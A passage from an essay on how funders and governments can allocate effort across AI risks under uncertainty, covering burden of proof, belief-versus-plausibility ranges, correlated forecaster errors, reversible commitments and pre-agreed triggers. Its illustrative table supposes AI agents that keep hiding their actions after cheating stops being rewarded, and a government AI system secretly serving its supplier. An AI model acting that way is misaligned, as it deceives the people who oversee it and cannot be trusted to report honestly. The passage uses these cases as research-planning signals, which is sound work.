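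The reply is limited because it shows only which side of a threshold a government is betting on, and governments have reasons besides expected cost for rejecting a policy. The deeper disagreement is over who has to prove their case. Price puts the burden on people who dismiss an extinction risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others because of one. The proof needed should depend on the policy. A rough guess about the risk is enough to justify paying for hospital backups, which restricts hardly anyone, whereas a long halt to AI development needs a much better justification because it would affect almost everyone.

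Resilience also helps less against extinction than against other disasters, because a society can recover only if some of its people survive. It can still help by stopping an attack early. But a planner who funded only policies that are useful even if the risk is negligible would leave out protection that is useful only in the worst case.

Another option is to keep the numbers but separate evidence from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for a star, is one in six. *Plausibility*, whatever the evidence hasn't ruled out, is four in six, because all three hidden sides might have stars. If a star wins $100, a player who cares only about average winnings should pay $10 to roll the die and refuse to pay $70, whatever is on the hidden sides.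 At $40, the right choice depends on how many of the hidden sides have stars.

A 25% estimate of extinction could mean that someone has strong evidence on both sides, or hardly any evidence and is guessing. Lohn gives an example of the second case, in which the range runs from a belief of 0.1% to a plausibility of 99.7%. A range that wide is a good reason to fund research, but a government can't use it to decide whether to halt AI development.

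### Who should hedge?

Karnofsky recommends diversification for large funders, but not for someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year. Individual researchers can specialise too, as long as others cover the remaining risks. Governments can fund many kinds of research at once, but they have less freedom to diversify their big decisions, since a country can't both halt AI development and continue it.

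Relying on the field to balance itself works only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose power concentration is a serious risk, and each of five funders has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five dismiss it is about 0.2%. If they all rely on the same risk model, that chance is still 30%. The five organisations would look equally diverse from outside in both cases.

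The same problem affects groups of forecasters. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, then:

Error variance of the average = error variance of one forecast × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The average of 100 independent forecasts has a hundredth of the variance of a single forecast. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has just over half the variance of a single forecast, so the 100 forecasters are about as reliable as two independent ones. Adding another thousand like them would hardly help, but adding a few people with different training and assumptions might help a great deal.

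Scientists with the same evidence may still disagree about which approaches are valuable, because they judge them by different standards. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* criticises models of scientific research that assume they will agree. A field that hires only people who share one standard could therefore lose some of its variety without anyone noticing, even if its researchers came from many universities and countries.

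A large funder can check for shared errors by asking whether all its grantees would be wrong if a particular assumption failed. For example, if every programme it supports depends on powerful AI arriving before 2035, spreading money across misuse, misalignment and power concentration gives no protection against a mistake about timing. The funder would need to support some work that would still be useful if powerful AI arrived later.

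### Agreeing in advance when to change course

A planner who expects to learn more should prefer commitments that are easy to reverse. Suppose the planner from the first example will spend the same budget in each of two periods and find out after the first which model is right. Starting with the split and then switching to the best plan achieves 7 + 10 = 17, whichever model is right. If the planner can reverse plan A, starting with it is still better when they are more than two-thirds confident in model A. If they can't reverse it, plan A achieves 20 over the two periods when model A is right and only 2 when model B is right, so they need to be more than 83% confident to choose it.

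A law that expires after three years is easier to reverse than the public release of a model, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Other commitments are harder to reverse than they first appear. A rule that restricts AI to a few companies might begin as temporary, but those companies would then have money and a reason to defend it. A funder that closes a team may need years to rebuild it.

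Planners can also decide in advance what would make them change course. In the climate study, the carbon tax rose each year but returned to its starting level if economic growth fell too far. Each subsidy ended once the technology had won enough of the market, or if it had not done so after a set number of years. Open Philanthropy considered a similar rule for dividing money between its worldviews. Long-term causes would get more if the risk of civilisation collapsing permanently within 100 years rose above one threshold, and near-term causes would get more if it fell below another.

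People disagree about the risk, so each side of that deal could claim that its condition had been met. Events that outsiders can observe make better triggers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a record on them, but they warn that the milestones are often poorly defined. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040, which the question defined as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A funder that moved its money when AI passed those exams would be responding to weak evidence about misuse or misalignment.

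Better triggers would be closer to the harm. The events in this table are only illustrations.

| Event | Change in effort |
|---|---|
| Agents keep hiding their actions after developers stop rewarding cheating | More for research on deception |
| Independent tests find that an AI model greatly helps novices make a pathogen | More for screening DNA orders |
| Inspectors find that a government's AI system secretly serves its supplier | More for work on power concentration |
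| Repeated, realistic tests find none of these | Some of the extra money returns to other risks |

The last row matters because budgets rise more easily than they fall. Triggers that could only increase spending on a risk would keep money on that risk, much as rules kept American emergency grants focused on terrorism.

Sudden budget changes also cause problems. Open Philanthropy found that specialist staff work better with stable budgets, and it preferred to reduce a programme gradually over several years. A funder could keep most of its budget stable and reserve perhaps a tenth to reallocate when a trigger event happens. Someone whose own budget is not at stake should decide whether the event has happened, since a team that would lose money has an incentive to say it hasn't.
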